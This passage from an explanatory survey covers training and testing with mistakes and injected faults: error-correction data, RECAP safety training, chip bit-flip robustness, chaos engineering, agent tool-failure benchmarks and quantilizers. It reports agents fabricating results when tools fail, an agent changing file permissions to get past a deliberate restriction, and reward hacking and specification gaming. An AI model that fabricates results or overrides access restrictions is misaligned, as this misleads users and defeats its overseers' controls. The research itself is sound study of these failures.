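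They then had four people teach a real robot to push food packages aside in a cupboard until it could reach a mustard bottle. Each policy learned from 40 demonstrations, and DART added noise to the last 30. The robot succeeded 49% of the time after plain copying and 79% with DART when the noise had three times the variance of the measured errors. With six times the variance, success fell to 72%, perhaps because that much noise made it hard for people to demonstrate the task.

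The comparison with DAgger is incomplete because the researchers didn't test DAgger on the real robot. In simulation, the expert was a program that could always supply the right action and never got tired, so the results don't reflect the demands DAgger makes on people. They also don't reflect the confusion that DART's noise may cause a human expert.

### Corrected mistakes in pretraining data

A language model also has to continue from its own mistakes, because it generates each token from the ones before it. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model does better if its pretraining data contain mistakes followed by corrections.

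One study used school-style problems generated by a program, such as working out how many backpacks a school has from a list of facts about its film studios and dance studios. Each step of a solution names a quantity and then computes it from earlier ones. The arithmetic is easy, so a model's usual mistake is to name a quantity before it has computed the others that quantity depends on. It can't erase the name, so it goes on to compute a wrong value.

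The researchers inserted false starts of this kind. Before each correct step, their program had a fixed chance, called the retry rate, of naming a quantity that couldn't be computed yet and then adding a special marker meaning "go back". The same chance applied again after each false start, so several could come in a row. A retry rate of 50% produced an average of one false start per step. All models trained on the same number of tokens, so those with more mistakes in their data trained on fewer problems.

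The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on a mix of easy and hard test problems. In the third column, the loss leaves out the false starts, so the model reads them but doesn't learn to write them. The fake mistakes in the last column come from a method that takes less work.

| Retry rate | Real mistakes | Real mistakes, left out of the loss | Fake mistakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.8 |
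| 5% | 93.3 | 93.1 | 94.1 |
| 10% | 94.9 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
| 20% | 96.2 | 96.3 | 95.1 |
| 50% | 97.5 | 97.7 | 74.6 |

The gains were largest on long problems. Some models trained on solutions with up to 15 operations, and the researchers tested them on problems that needed 23. Accuracy on these problems rose from 78% with no mistakes in the training data to 94% at a retry rate of 50%.

#### Why the models didn't make more mistakes

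Models trained with a retry rate of 20% went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, even on long problems, although their training data contained many errors. At 50%, they went back two to four times per problem, and less often if the loss had left out the false starts. The models' correct solutions also contained almost no unnecessary steps.

This is because the errors were spread over many possibilities. Suppose there are two correct next steps and eight wrong ones at some point, and half the training examples contain a false start there. Each correct step then has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that picks the most probable continuation still picks a correct one. Random wrong labels on handwritten digits did little harm for the same reason.

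#### Detecting an error and correcting it

Even when a model had been trained without mistakes, a small classifier that read its internal values could predict with 99% accuracy whether a quantity the model had just named was ready to compute. Ye and colleagues used it to make the model try again whenever the classifier detected an error. On one set of 23-operation problems, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. The model often made another mistake because it was drawing again from the same probabilities, and the classifier still missed some errors.

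Models also had difficulty learning to correct mistakes after pretraining. The researchers took a model pretrained without mistakes and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further on new examples. With LoRA, which makes fine-tuning less resource-intensive by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones, average accuracy at a retry rate of 20% ranged from 85.2% to 92.9%, compared with 91.8% before fine-tuning. Adjusting all the weights raised average accuracy to 96.9%, but took as much training as the original pretraining. The researchers conclude that developers should include corrected mistakes in pretraining.

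Real text doesn't come with a program that generates perfect mistakes, so the researchers also tried fake ones that can be made without understanding the problem. They took a quantity from later in a correct solution and inserted its name earlier as a false start. Fake mistakes worked about as well as real ones at low rates but very badly at 50%. Some of them were steps that the model could have taken at that point, so the data probably taught it to reject good steps. Leaving the fake mistakes out of the loss didn't help, and average accuracy was 73.1%. That result fits the explanation, because the model was still learning to write the "go back" marker after a valid step.

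These results are strong, but they cover only a narrow kind of error. The marker always came right after the name of the quantity, before any wrong calculation, and the problems had no ambiguous wording or difficult arithmetic. An error in a real proof or program may go unnoticed for pages.

### Starting from flawed reasoning

Reasoning models are language models that write out a line of reasoning before they answer. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning, which rewards good final answers. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces RECAP, a version of this training that starts the model from the opening of a flawed line of reasoning and rewards it only if it still reaches a good answer.

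For harmful requests, the flawed opening favours helping, and the model earns a high reward by rejecting it and answering safely. For harmless requests that sound suspicious, such as how to stop a running Python process, the flawed opening favours refusing, and the model has to override it and help.

The training data contained 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones and 3,000 maths problems. For about half of the requests, and none of the maths problems, the model had to continue from an opening that contained flawed reasoning. The model wrote 16 continuations for each prompt. The training program then raised the probability of the tokens in continuations with above-average rewards and lowered it for tokens in the rest. It adjusted only the tokens after the flawed opening, so the model never learned to write the opening.

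The table compares two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, before this training, after ordinary reinforcement learning on the same prompts, and after RECAP. All figures are percentages, averaged over three runs.

| Model and training | Harmful requests answered safely | The same, from a flawed start | Harmless requests answered | Maths problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion, before | 57.8 | 45.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
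| 8 billion, ordinary | 96.8 | 79.2 | 78.0 | 82.2 |
| 8 billion, RECAP | 99.7 | 98.7 | 91.9 | 83.6 |
| 14 billion, before | 68.7 | 49.2 | 96.0 | 86.4 |
| 14 billion, ordinary | 99.0 | 80.5 | 96.8 | 88.8 |
| 14 billion, RECAP | 99.0 | 98.1 | 96.8 | 90.0 |

Ordinary training already made both models safe on direct requests, so RECAP had little room to improve there. Its main benefit was in recovery from a flawed start, where safety rose by about 18 to 19 points. Ordinary training also made the smaller model refuse many harmless requests, which RECAP prevented. The differences in maths are small, and on a harder competition test RECAP only kept the models at their original level. RECAP therefore doesn't seem to damage mathematical ability, but these results are weak evidence of any improvement.

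Another language model judged most of the safety results. Peng and colleagues also had human raters check a sample of 250 replies. The raters judged 82% safe after ordinary training and 93% safe after RECAP, close to the automatic scores.

In separate tests on the 8-billion-parameter model, safety was highest when about half of the harmful requests began with flawed reasoning. When all of them did, safety fell and the model refused more harmless requests. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the model never having practised starting a line of reasoning on its own. Openings with sound reasoning worked worse than no openings, because the model could earn the reward by following them and had nothing to correct.

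#### Rare failures on easy problems

Flawed starts can also help when a model has become too good at its training problems. If all 16 attempts at a problem are right, they earn the same reward, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. A model that is right 95% of the time gets all 16 right 44% of the time.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, used a model's rare failures as starting points for training. They ran a model with 1.5 billion parameters 128 times on each of 7,500 maths problems and found 2,147 problems that it got wrong between one and seven times. For each of these, they took one wrong attempt, cut it off at the point from which the model would still recover about half the time, and started training from there. A 50% success rate gives the most variation in reward, so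 the model has the most to learn from.

Average accuracy on five maths tests rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same problems raised it only to 40.7%, while training on an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty raised it to 44.0%. The cut-off made little difference, since cutting every wrong attempt in half gave 44.3%. But adding the problems the model still often got wrong, without flawed starts, lowered the result to 42.3%. When the gains levelled off, Kim and colleagues collected new failures from the improved model, and accuracy rose again. DAgger also collects new mistakes from the current policy.

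After this training, the model recovered better from wrong early steps but benefited slightly less from right ones, because it was more likely to depart from them. Changing course too readily could be a problem in itself. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, gave three reasoning models correct solutions to competition problems and found that the models sometimes disregarded them and went on to reach a wrong answer. Those models hadn't trained on flawed starts in this way, so the result doesn't show that such training causes the problem, but it is a reason to test models from correct starts as well as wrong ones.

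### When a model learns the errors

All these methods risk teaching a model the mistakes themselves, which happens if nothing in the data corrects them. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on worked solutions to school maths problems, then repeated this with errors in 10% to 100% of the solutions. They used six kinds of error they had seen in a model's own work, such as multiplying instead of dividing or leaving out a step. In a third of the faulty versions, a program carried the error through to a wrong final answer. In another third, only the reasoning was wrong, and in the rest, only the answer was.

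When trained on correct solutions, the model solved 43.6% of the test problems within two attempts. When every training solution contained an error, it solved an average of 13.8%, and with the most damaging kind of error it solved almost none. Unlike the false starts in Ye and colleagues' data, these errors were neither marked nor corrected, so the model had no way to tell them from good steps.

A correction that follows the error therefore seems to be the most important safeguard. A marker helps show where the error is, but it has to be accurate, as the fake mistakes showed. RECAP worked without a marker because its training never rewarded the flawed opening and gave a high reward only for a good final answer.

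Several methods from 2026 also avoid rewarding errors by leaving them out of the loss. In *Reflective Recovery* (2026), the model receives the problem and its own wrong beginning, and the loss covers only the correct continuation. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise excludes a wrong first answer from the loss, but the model still receives that answer before it writes a critique and a revision. It also trains the model to stop after the critique if the first answer was right, which should discourage needless revision.

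The effect of leaving mistakes out of the loss depends on the training. It made almost no difference when Ye and colleagues included real mistakes in the pretraining data. In their smallest LoRA fine-tuning, however, average accuracy was 90.5% when the loss excluded the mistakes and 85.2% when it included them. The experiments didn't vary the other safeguards one at a time, so the evidence for markers and corrections comes from comparing studies that used different models and problems.

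Some methods delete an error from the model's context after the model detects it. In *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026), the model writes an instruction to go back and gives a reason. In the paper's Sudoku tests, for example, the reason might be that a step must fill exactly one empty cell. The surrounding program then deletes the failed steps and leaves a short note about what went wrong. Training has to include such notes, because learning when to go back doesn't teach a model how to continue afterwards.

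A related method applies to diffusion language models, which fill in a row of blanks over several rounds instead of writing from left to right. They tend to keep a wrong word if they filled it in with high confidence. *Revise, Don't Freeze* (2026) hides parts of a text, lets the model guess them, and keeps the most confident 30% of the guesses, including any that are wrong. The model then learns to restore the original text. About half of the training steps use ordinary blanks instead, so that the model keeps its basic ability to fill them in.

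Reinforcement learning can also repair a model that has already learned errors. Misra and colleagues fine-tuned models on the faulty solutions, then rewarded them for correct final answers. Average accuracy returned to about 60% regardless of the share of faulty solutions, within half a percentage point of a model first fine-tuned on correct ones. Reinforcement learning without prior fine-tuning reached only 35%. The researchers conclude that a model mainly learns how to lay out a solution from fine-tuning and learns to reason correctly from the rewards.

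Fine-tuning on eight very short examples with wrong sums led to 69.3% after reinforcement learning, compared with 60.9% for eight similar examples with correct sums. Wrong sums are unlikely to be better training examples, so the gap may mostly reflect variation between training runs. The repair also needs problems whose answers a program can check, and a model that sometimes gets them right. This model had solved 22% on the first attempt before any of the training.

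## Injected faults in chips, servers and AI agents

A model that recovers well from its own mistakes can still fail when something it depends on breaks, such as a memory chip, a server or a database. Engineers prepare for this with fault injection, which means causing such faults on purpose during training or testing. Training with faults teaches the model to tolerate them better, while testing only reveals weaknesses that someone then has to fix. Researchers have trained networks with chip faults, tested web services with server faults, and both trained and tested AI agents with injected faults.

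### Flipped bits

A chip stores each weight as a row of bits, and the harm from one wrong bit depends on its position. For example, a chip might store weights between −1 and 1 as eight-bit whole numbers from −127 to 127, so that one unit stands for 1/127, or about 0.008. A weight of 0.30 becomes 38, which is 00100110 in binary. Flipping the last bit gives 39 and raises the weight to 0.31. Flipping the first bit gives −90 and lowers the weight to −0.71, because the first bit counts for −128 in the usual format.

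Engineers may accept some flipped bits to save energy. Power use falls with the square of the supply voltage, but below a certain voltage memory cells start to fail, and the error rate grows exponentially as the voltage drops further. In *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2020) estimate that a network able to tolerate errors in 1% of its bits would cut the energy used for memory access by about 30%. Common error-correcting codes can't repair two wrong bits in the same 64-bit word, and at a 1% error rate 13.5% of words have at least two.

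One experiment tested a network with 5.5 million weights on CIFAR-10. At eight bits per weight, an error rate of 1% flips about 440,000 bits. The effect of these errors depended heavily on how the chip stored the weights. When all layers shared one range of values, the network got 86% of images wrong with 0.05% of its bits flipped. When each layer had its own range, a flip in a layer of small weights caused only a small change, and the network got 5.5% wrong at the same error rate. Both versions got less than 5% wrong without flipped bits, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have revealed the difference.

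Capping the size of the weights also helped. Suppose a score of 10 comes from a single weight of 10, in a layer whose weights range from −10 to 10. Flipping the weight's first bit reduces both the weight and the score to about 0. If no weight may exceed 0.1, the network needs 100 weights to reach the same score, and flipping the first bit of one of them lowers the score only to 9.9. Adding noise to the inputs of a linear model also encourages it to spread its reliance across many weights.

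The cap works only if training still pushes the network towards high scores. Label smoothing, which is used to reduce overconfidence, weakens that push. With a cap of 0.15, adding label smoothing raised the error from 13.1% to 29.4% when 1% of the bits in memory were flipped.

#### Training with random bit errors

Stutz and colleagues then added random flips during training. At each step, the program computes one gradient with the intact weights and another with a copy that has random bits flipped, then uses both to adjust the intact weights. The flips begin only after the loss has fallen to a set level, because errors from the start can prevent the network from learning at all. The table shows the percentage of test images that each network got wrong. The last two rows use a cap of 0.1.

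| Training | No flipped bits | 0.5% flipped | 1% flipped | 1.5% flipped |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust storage format only | 4.3 | 11.3 | 32.1 | 68.7 |
| Format and capped weights | 4.8 | 7.0 | 8.9 | 12.2 |
| Format, capped weights and random flips | 4.9 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 8.7 |

Capping the weights accounts for most of the improvement, though it involves no randomness. Randomly flipping bits during training matters more when errors are common and each weight has few bits. On handwritten digits, with two bits per weight and 12.5% of the bits flipped, a network with capped weights got 90% wrong, which is no better than guessing. Random flips in training reduced the error rate to 0.9%.

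The pattern of flipped bits has to change during training. Every chip has its own pattern of weak cells, and earlier researchers had measured that pattern and trained the network for it. Stutz and colleagues trained a network on one fixed pattern with 2.5% of the bits flipped. It got 7.4% of images wrong with that pattern and 61.6% wrong with random patterns at the same rate. Fixed-pattern training could fail even on the same chip at a higher voltage, where fewer bits flip. In a version without the cap, the error rate rose from 7.9% to 14.1% when the share of flipped bits fell to 1%, although the network had trained on all the remaining flips. It had apparently come to depend on the missing ones.

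Random bit flips also do less damage than flips an attacker selects, so *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) adds training on flips chosen to do as much damage as possible.

### Noisy arithmetic on analogue chips

An analogue chip makes small errors in almost every calculation, unlike a digital chip, which makes occasional errors at low voltage. In a typical design, the conductance of a memory cell represents a weight and a voltage represents an input. The current through the cell is their product, and the currents from many cells add up on a shared wire. This takes far less energy than digital arithmetic, but the cells are never exact, differ from chip to chip, and behave differently as the temperature changes.

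Language models designed for digital chips lose accuracy on analogue hardware. Digital systems often round each of a model's weights to four bits, which leaves only 16 possible values. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) report that off-the-shelf models on analogue hardware perform worse than even these rounded digital models. They retrained Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B to tolerate noise and coarse rounding. Under analogue noise, both retrained models performed about as well as digital versions with four-bit weights and eight-bit activations. They also worked well on low-precision digital chips.

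A model retrained to tolerate noise can still lose accuracy as noise increases. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) describes a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, trained at a simulated noise level of 6.7%. On HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short text, accuracy was 78.9% for the digital baseline without noise, 75.3% at 4% noise and 67.7% at 6.7%. In a more detailed simulation of one type of analogue memory, it was 76.2%. These figures don't show how far accuracy would fall without such training.

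Klein's 2025 thesis, *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks*, compared several ways of protecting networks from noisy arithmetic. Training with noise worked best, but only when its characteristics matched those of the noise in use. That match is hard to guarantee on a chip whose temperature changes, so Klein varies the strength of the noise during training, much as roboticists vary friction in a simulator. Klein also adds noise to one layer at a time to find out which layers need the most protection.

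Retraining a large language model is expensive, and much of the evidence so far comes from small models. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) reports that the earlier studies it reviews used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Some researchers try to avoid retraining, for example by rescaling the numbers before they reach the analogue part of the chip.

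### Chaos engineering

Large websites run on thousands of servers, and some are always failing. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) describes how Netflix prepared for this with a program called Chaos Monkey. It shuts down randomly chosen virtual machines (simulated computers that share physical servers) that are serving real customers. It runs only during working hours, when engineers are there to respond.

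Chaos Monkey made Netflix more reliable by changing how its engineers designed software. They knew the tool might shut down any server on an ordinary weekday, so they built software that would keep working without that server. Netflix later simulated larger failures, including the loss of an entire region of Amazon's data centres.

Chaos engineering turned this practice into a kind of controlled experiment. Basiri and colleagues illustrate it with Netflix's bookmark service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching:

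1. **Define normal behaviour.** Netflix counts how many viewers start a video each second, a number that follows a predictable daily pattern.
2. **Predict the effect of a fault.** If the bookmark service fails, videos should simply start from the beginning, so the number of starts should hardly change.
3. **Inject the fault.** Engineers make bookmark requests fail for one group of viewers and leave a similar group alone.
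4. **Limit the damage.** They keep both groups small and stop early if internal measurements, such as response times, show trouble. Engineers call the extent of the possible harm the "blast radius", as *Observability and Chaos Engineering on System Calls for Containerized Applications in Docker* (2019) explains.
5. **Repair and repeat.** If fewer viewers in the first group start a video, the engineers have found a weakness. They fix it and run the experiment again.

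Netflix experiments on its live service because no test version reproduces all the interactions between the service's parts. For example, one part may return a temporary error, and a cache (a store of recent answers) may save that error and give it to everyone who makes the same request, even though each part seems to work when engineers test it alone. Basiri and colleagues cite a study that found that 92% of catastrophic system failures came from mishandled non-fatal errors.

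A successful experiment also loses its value as the software changes, so Netflix repeats its experiments. *Automating chaos experiments in production* (Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues, 2019) describes a platform that generates and runs them automatically.

### What AI agents do when their tools fail

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling software tools, such as a database or a booking system. Tasks can take many steps, so even rare failures add up. Suppose a task has 50 steps, each step has a 2% chance of failing, and any failed step makes the whole task fail. The agent succeeds with probability 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If it recovers from nine in ten failures, the chance that a step ruins the task falls to 0.2%, and the chance of success rises to 0.998⁵⁰, or 90%. Halving the failure rate without recovery would raise the chance of success only to about 60%.

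*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) measured how often agents recovered from faults, using two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, on 20 tasks such as booking a flight. About 17.5% of tool calls went wrong. Some timed out or hit a limit on the number of requests, and others returned incomplete, outdated or reorganized data. Agents that alternated between reasoning and calling tools recovered from 38 of 47 faults, or 81%. Agents that also wrote reflections on their failures recovered from 35 of 52, or 67%. In the 50-step example, agents with these recovery rates would succeed 83% and 72% of the time.

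With so few faults, the difference between the two designs could be due to chance. So could Gupta's finding that request limits do the most harm. Agents succeeded in 75 of 80 attempts (93.75%) when request limits were the only fault, and in 79 of 80 (98.75%) when timeouts were.

#### Error messages and wrong answers

Newer models still do badly when a tool returns a wrong answer that looks normal. In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) built ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks. Each fault hits a chosen tool, so every model faces the same difficulty. The tool returns either an error message or a wrong but plausible output, such as a negative number of items in stock. A temporary fault affects only the first call, so trying again is enough. If the fault is permanent, the agent has to find another route, or stop if there is none.

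The table shows the percentage of tasks completed. In the rows marked "warned", the agent's instructions included advice about tool failures.

| Model | No fault | Temporary error message | Permanent error message | Temporary wrong output | Permanent wrong output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 27.0 | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | 76.3 | 75.5 | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 |
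| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3 | 59.8 | 30.0 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned | 68.8 | 65.3 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 34.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.5 | 36.5 | 22.8 | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| MiniMax-M2.7, warned | 55.5 | 44.3 | 25.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |

GPT-5.5 completed 70% of tasks when no faults were injected and an average of 31% across the four kinds of fault. The warning raised Gemini's success rate on tasks with temporary wrong outputs from 7% to 43%, so the model could often recover but didn't usually check. The warning helped MiniMax much less. It also lowered Gemini's success rate on tasks without injected faults by 2.5 points, which matters because most tool calls in ordinary use succeed.

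#### Made-up answers

An agent that reports a failure does less harm than one that covers it up. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, therefore separated honest failures from fabrications, in which the agent states a wrong or unsupported result as fact. They tested four agents on 30 tasks involving real files and databases, with nine kinds of injected fault. In one case, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, 32,000 dollars, as the total revenue. The correct total was 48,750 dollars.

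The table shows how some of the faults affected the results, in percent, averaged over the four agents.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Incomplete data | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Garbled data | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Timeout | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Database locked | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |
| Permission denied | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |

Kaynar and colleagues found that agents were less likely to invent an answer when they had retried a failing tool more times. When a tool kept returning an error, agents that had tried the same call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7% of runs, compared with 21% for those that had retried at most once. When a tool returned incomplete or garbled data, the agents rarely called it again, apparently because they hadn't noticed anything wrong.

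A model's ability to recover from faults is partly separate from its tendency to fabricate. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 (63% against 68%) but fabricated more than three times as often (19% against 5.5%). Llama-3.1-8B did worst on both measures, with 19% correct and 26% fabricated. The researchers conclude that the kind of fault matters more than the model. In their data, the kind of fault explains 6% of the variation in fabrication and the model explains 4%, so most of the variation has other causes.

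An agent may also depend on other agents. MAS-FIRE, a 2026 study that Kaynar and colleagues cite, injects faults into groups of agents by altering their prompts, rewriting their replies and interfering with message delivery.

### Repairing an agent after a test

These tests don't improve an agent unless someone acts on the results. Kaynar and colleagues added a monitor that combines a second, stronger language model with ordinary code. The code checks whether the main figures in the agent's answer appear in any tool output, and it recalculates sums and averages. If the monitor finds a problem, the agent can revise its answer. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%.

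The monitor helped least with incomplete data, where fabrications fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. An incomplete table produces no error message, and nothing the agent received contradicts the total of its rows, so the agent may not notice that data is missing. Telling the agents never to invent values reduced fabrication overall but didn't help with this fault.

Retrying is the simplest repair, and software for building agents now often includes it. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) notes that one Google plugin retries a failed tool up to three times and guides the model in reflecting on the failure. But a retry can do harm if the action succeeded and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that books a flight, receives no confirmation and tries again may book two seats.

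Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, crashed an agent's software at chosen moments or delivered the same request twice. The software repeated the action in 117 of 200 trials without safeguards, but never with them. The safeguards gave each action a fixed identifier, so that the receiving system could ignore duplicates, and kept a lasting record of every action. After a crash, the software also checked with the receiving system whether the action had taken place. When Xu removed this check, there were still no duplicates, but in all 100 trials where the crash came just after the action, the software couldn't determine whether the action had happened.

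The full set of safeguards cut the number of actions per second to about a seventh. Xu replayed recorded model outputs instead of running a live model, so the results concern the software around the agent. Training could not replace these safeguards, because a model can't work out from a missing reply whether a booking went through.

### Training an agent with faults

In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used faults to both test and train agents. Each tool call had a 40% chance of going wrong, with at most five faults per task and two in a row on the same tool. Across seven models and ten sets of tasks, success rates fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points.

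They then trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on customer-service tasks for a shop. In some tasks, the agent only had to retry. In others, a tool stayed blocked and the agent had to use a different one. When every route was blocked, it was supposed to hand the problem to a person. Purely random faults can't teach these distinctions reliably, because an agent can succeed by luck after retrying blindly or fail by bad luck after sensibly switching tools.

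They also tried giving the agent written notes that listed alternative tools, rules for when to retry or stop, and estimates of how often agents had recovered from each kind of error. The table shows success rates on 402 new tasks, in percent.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | No faults | With faults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 64.3 | 20.1 |
| Trained with faults | 64.5 | 26.4 |
| Original, with notes | 65.3 | 36.9 |
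| Trained with faults, with notes | 63.9 | 40.8 |

Success without faults hardly changed, so the training seems to have improved recovery specifically. The notes helped more than twice as much, without changing the model's weights. But they benefited from feedback that real users might not be able to provide, because the program updated its estimates after each task using the benchmark's verdict on whether the agent had succeeded.

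The trained model also improved only slightly on other kinds of task. Without notes, its success rate under faults rose by 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 points on a general test of tool use. For a model with 8 billion parameters, training raised success on the shop tasks from 33.3% to 37.4%, while using the notes alone gave 39.3%.

### Whether injected faults resemble real ones

The chip experiments are the most direct check, because engineers can measure where real memory fails. Stutz and colleagues tested a network trained on random bit flips against error patterns from two real chips. On the first chip, where failures were scattered much as in training, the network got 7.0% of images wrong with 0.86% of the bits flipped. On the second, failures lined up in columns and turned zeros into ones more often than the reverse, and the network got 9.0% wrong with 1.08% of the bits flipped.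 The robustness gained from training on random flips therefore carried over to a kind of pattern the training hadn't included, though not perfectly.

Small details of a simulated fault can change how an AI agent responds. Kaynar and colleagues made the same tool fail at the same point in the same tasks and varied only what it returned. Agents fabricated information in 35% of runs when the tool returned incomplete data, and in 16% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. A test that simulates every failure as an error message would miss the incomplete data, which is more dangerous because it leads to more fabrication.

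*PALADIN* (2025) trains agents on more than 50,000 examples of tool failures and recoveries, but GPT-5 simulated the tools in both training and testing. Some of the agents' improvement may come from familiarity with how GPT-5 simulates a broken tool.

Chen and colleagues describe their 40% fault rate as a deliberately severe test. When they lowered it in stages to 5%, the combination of training and notes still beat the original model by 9 to 22 points, so its advantage didn't depend on a high fault rate.

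Some apparent faults are deliberate restrictions. When Kaynar and colleagues let agents change the permissions on a file they couldn't read, DeepSeek-V4's success rate on those tasks rose from 10% to 82%. The benchmark counts this as recovery, but on a company's computers, someone may have locked the file for a good reason, so training an agent to overcome every refusal would make it less safe.

Chaos engineers reduce the guesswork by copying events from past outages and experimenting on the live system. *Maximizing Error Injection Realism for Chaos Engineering with System Calls* (2020) lists both among the field's principles, along with keeping side effects small. A failed bookmark delays a viewer by a few seconds, but a live experiment on an agent that makes payments could cost customers money.

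Real failures also tend to happen at the same time, while most injected ones are independent. Suppose again that 2% of steps fail, but because all the tools stop working on 2% of days. The agent then completes 98% of its 50-step tasks, instead of the 36% it would complete if failures were independent. Retrying on a bad day doesn't help, so the agent needs a different provider or a safe way to stop. Netflix tests for this kind of failure about once a month by treating a whole Amazon region as offline and sending its traffic elsewhere.

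## Quantilizers, which choose at random among good options

An AI agent can do harm even when all its tools work, if it pursues a flawed measure of success too well. To reduce this risk, *Quantilizers* (2016), by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a system called a quantilizer. It considers the options that a trusted source, such as a careful person, might choose, and picks at random from the top-scoring few percent rather than always taking the highest-scoring option. This limits how much more harm the system can do than the trusted source, even if nobody knows in advance what the harm would be.

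### Why the highest score misleads

A system that always takes the highest-scoring option tends to pick one whose score is too high. Suppose 100 options are equally good, and the system estimates the value of each with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1 point. The estimates are right on average, but the highest will be about 2.5 points too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

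An overestimated option can still be a good choice. If the true values and the errors follow bell curves of the same width, an option that scores 4 points above average is worth about 2 points above average, and one that scores 3 is worth about 1.5, so the higher-scoring option is still better. The serious damage comes from rare options with enormous errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the harm depends on how common very large errors are. If they are common enough, optimizing the measure can make the real outcome worse.

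A more thorough search is also more likely to find options that exploit flaws in the measure. If one option in 1,000 does this and outscores everything else, a search through 10 random options has a 1% chance of picking it, while a search through 1,000 has a 63% chance.

Real systems often find such flaws. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) mentions a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling endlessly to hit the same boost, which earned more points than finishing the race. Simulated creatures that were evolved to walk fast instead grew large legs and fell over.

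### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a score for each option, a fraction q and a base distribution, which gives the probability that the trusted source would take each option. The program ranks the options from highest to lowest score and goes down the list until their base probabilities add up to q. It then picks one of these options at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. If the last option would take the total past q, only the part of its probability needed to reach q counts.

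MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, gives the example of an AI system whose goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. The table uses invented numbers to show what different systems would do. The base distribution is the trades a careful human would make, which very occasionally set off a crash.

| Option | Estimated profit | Trader | q = 0.1 | q = 0.01 | Highest score |
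| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trade that sets off a crash | 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
| Undervalued shares | 15 | 9.9% | 99% | 90% | 0% |
| Index fund | 7 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cash | 1 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With q = 1, a quantilizer imitates the trader. As q shrinks towards zero, it gets closer to always taking the highest-scoring option the trader might have chosen.

### The guarantee

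Each option above the cut-off has its base probability divided by q, and every other option has less than that. Write D(a) for the probability that the base distribution gives to option a, Q(a) for the quantilizer's probability, and c(a) for the harm the option does, which can't be negative. Since Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q,

expected harm = Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a)c(a).

The last sum is the expected harm of the base distribution, so a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times as large. If the base distribution causes a disaster once in a million choices, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 10,000 choices. The engineer doesn't have to measure the harm or know which options cause it.

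This proof depends on the random choice. If people choose an option once in a million times, a system that always chooses it makes it a million times more likely. If all the harm comes from that option, the system does a million times as much harm as people do. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that adding a bonus for resembling human behaviour doesn't solve this, because the system will still tend to settle on a single action.

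Taylor also proved that no other method can get a higher expected score under the same limit on harm. If nothing is known about which options cause harm, one option might cause all of it, so the method can't multiply any option's probability by more than 1/q. The expected score is highest when the method multiplies the probabilities of the highest-scoring options by 1/q and drops the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

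#### Choosing q

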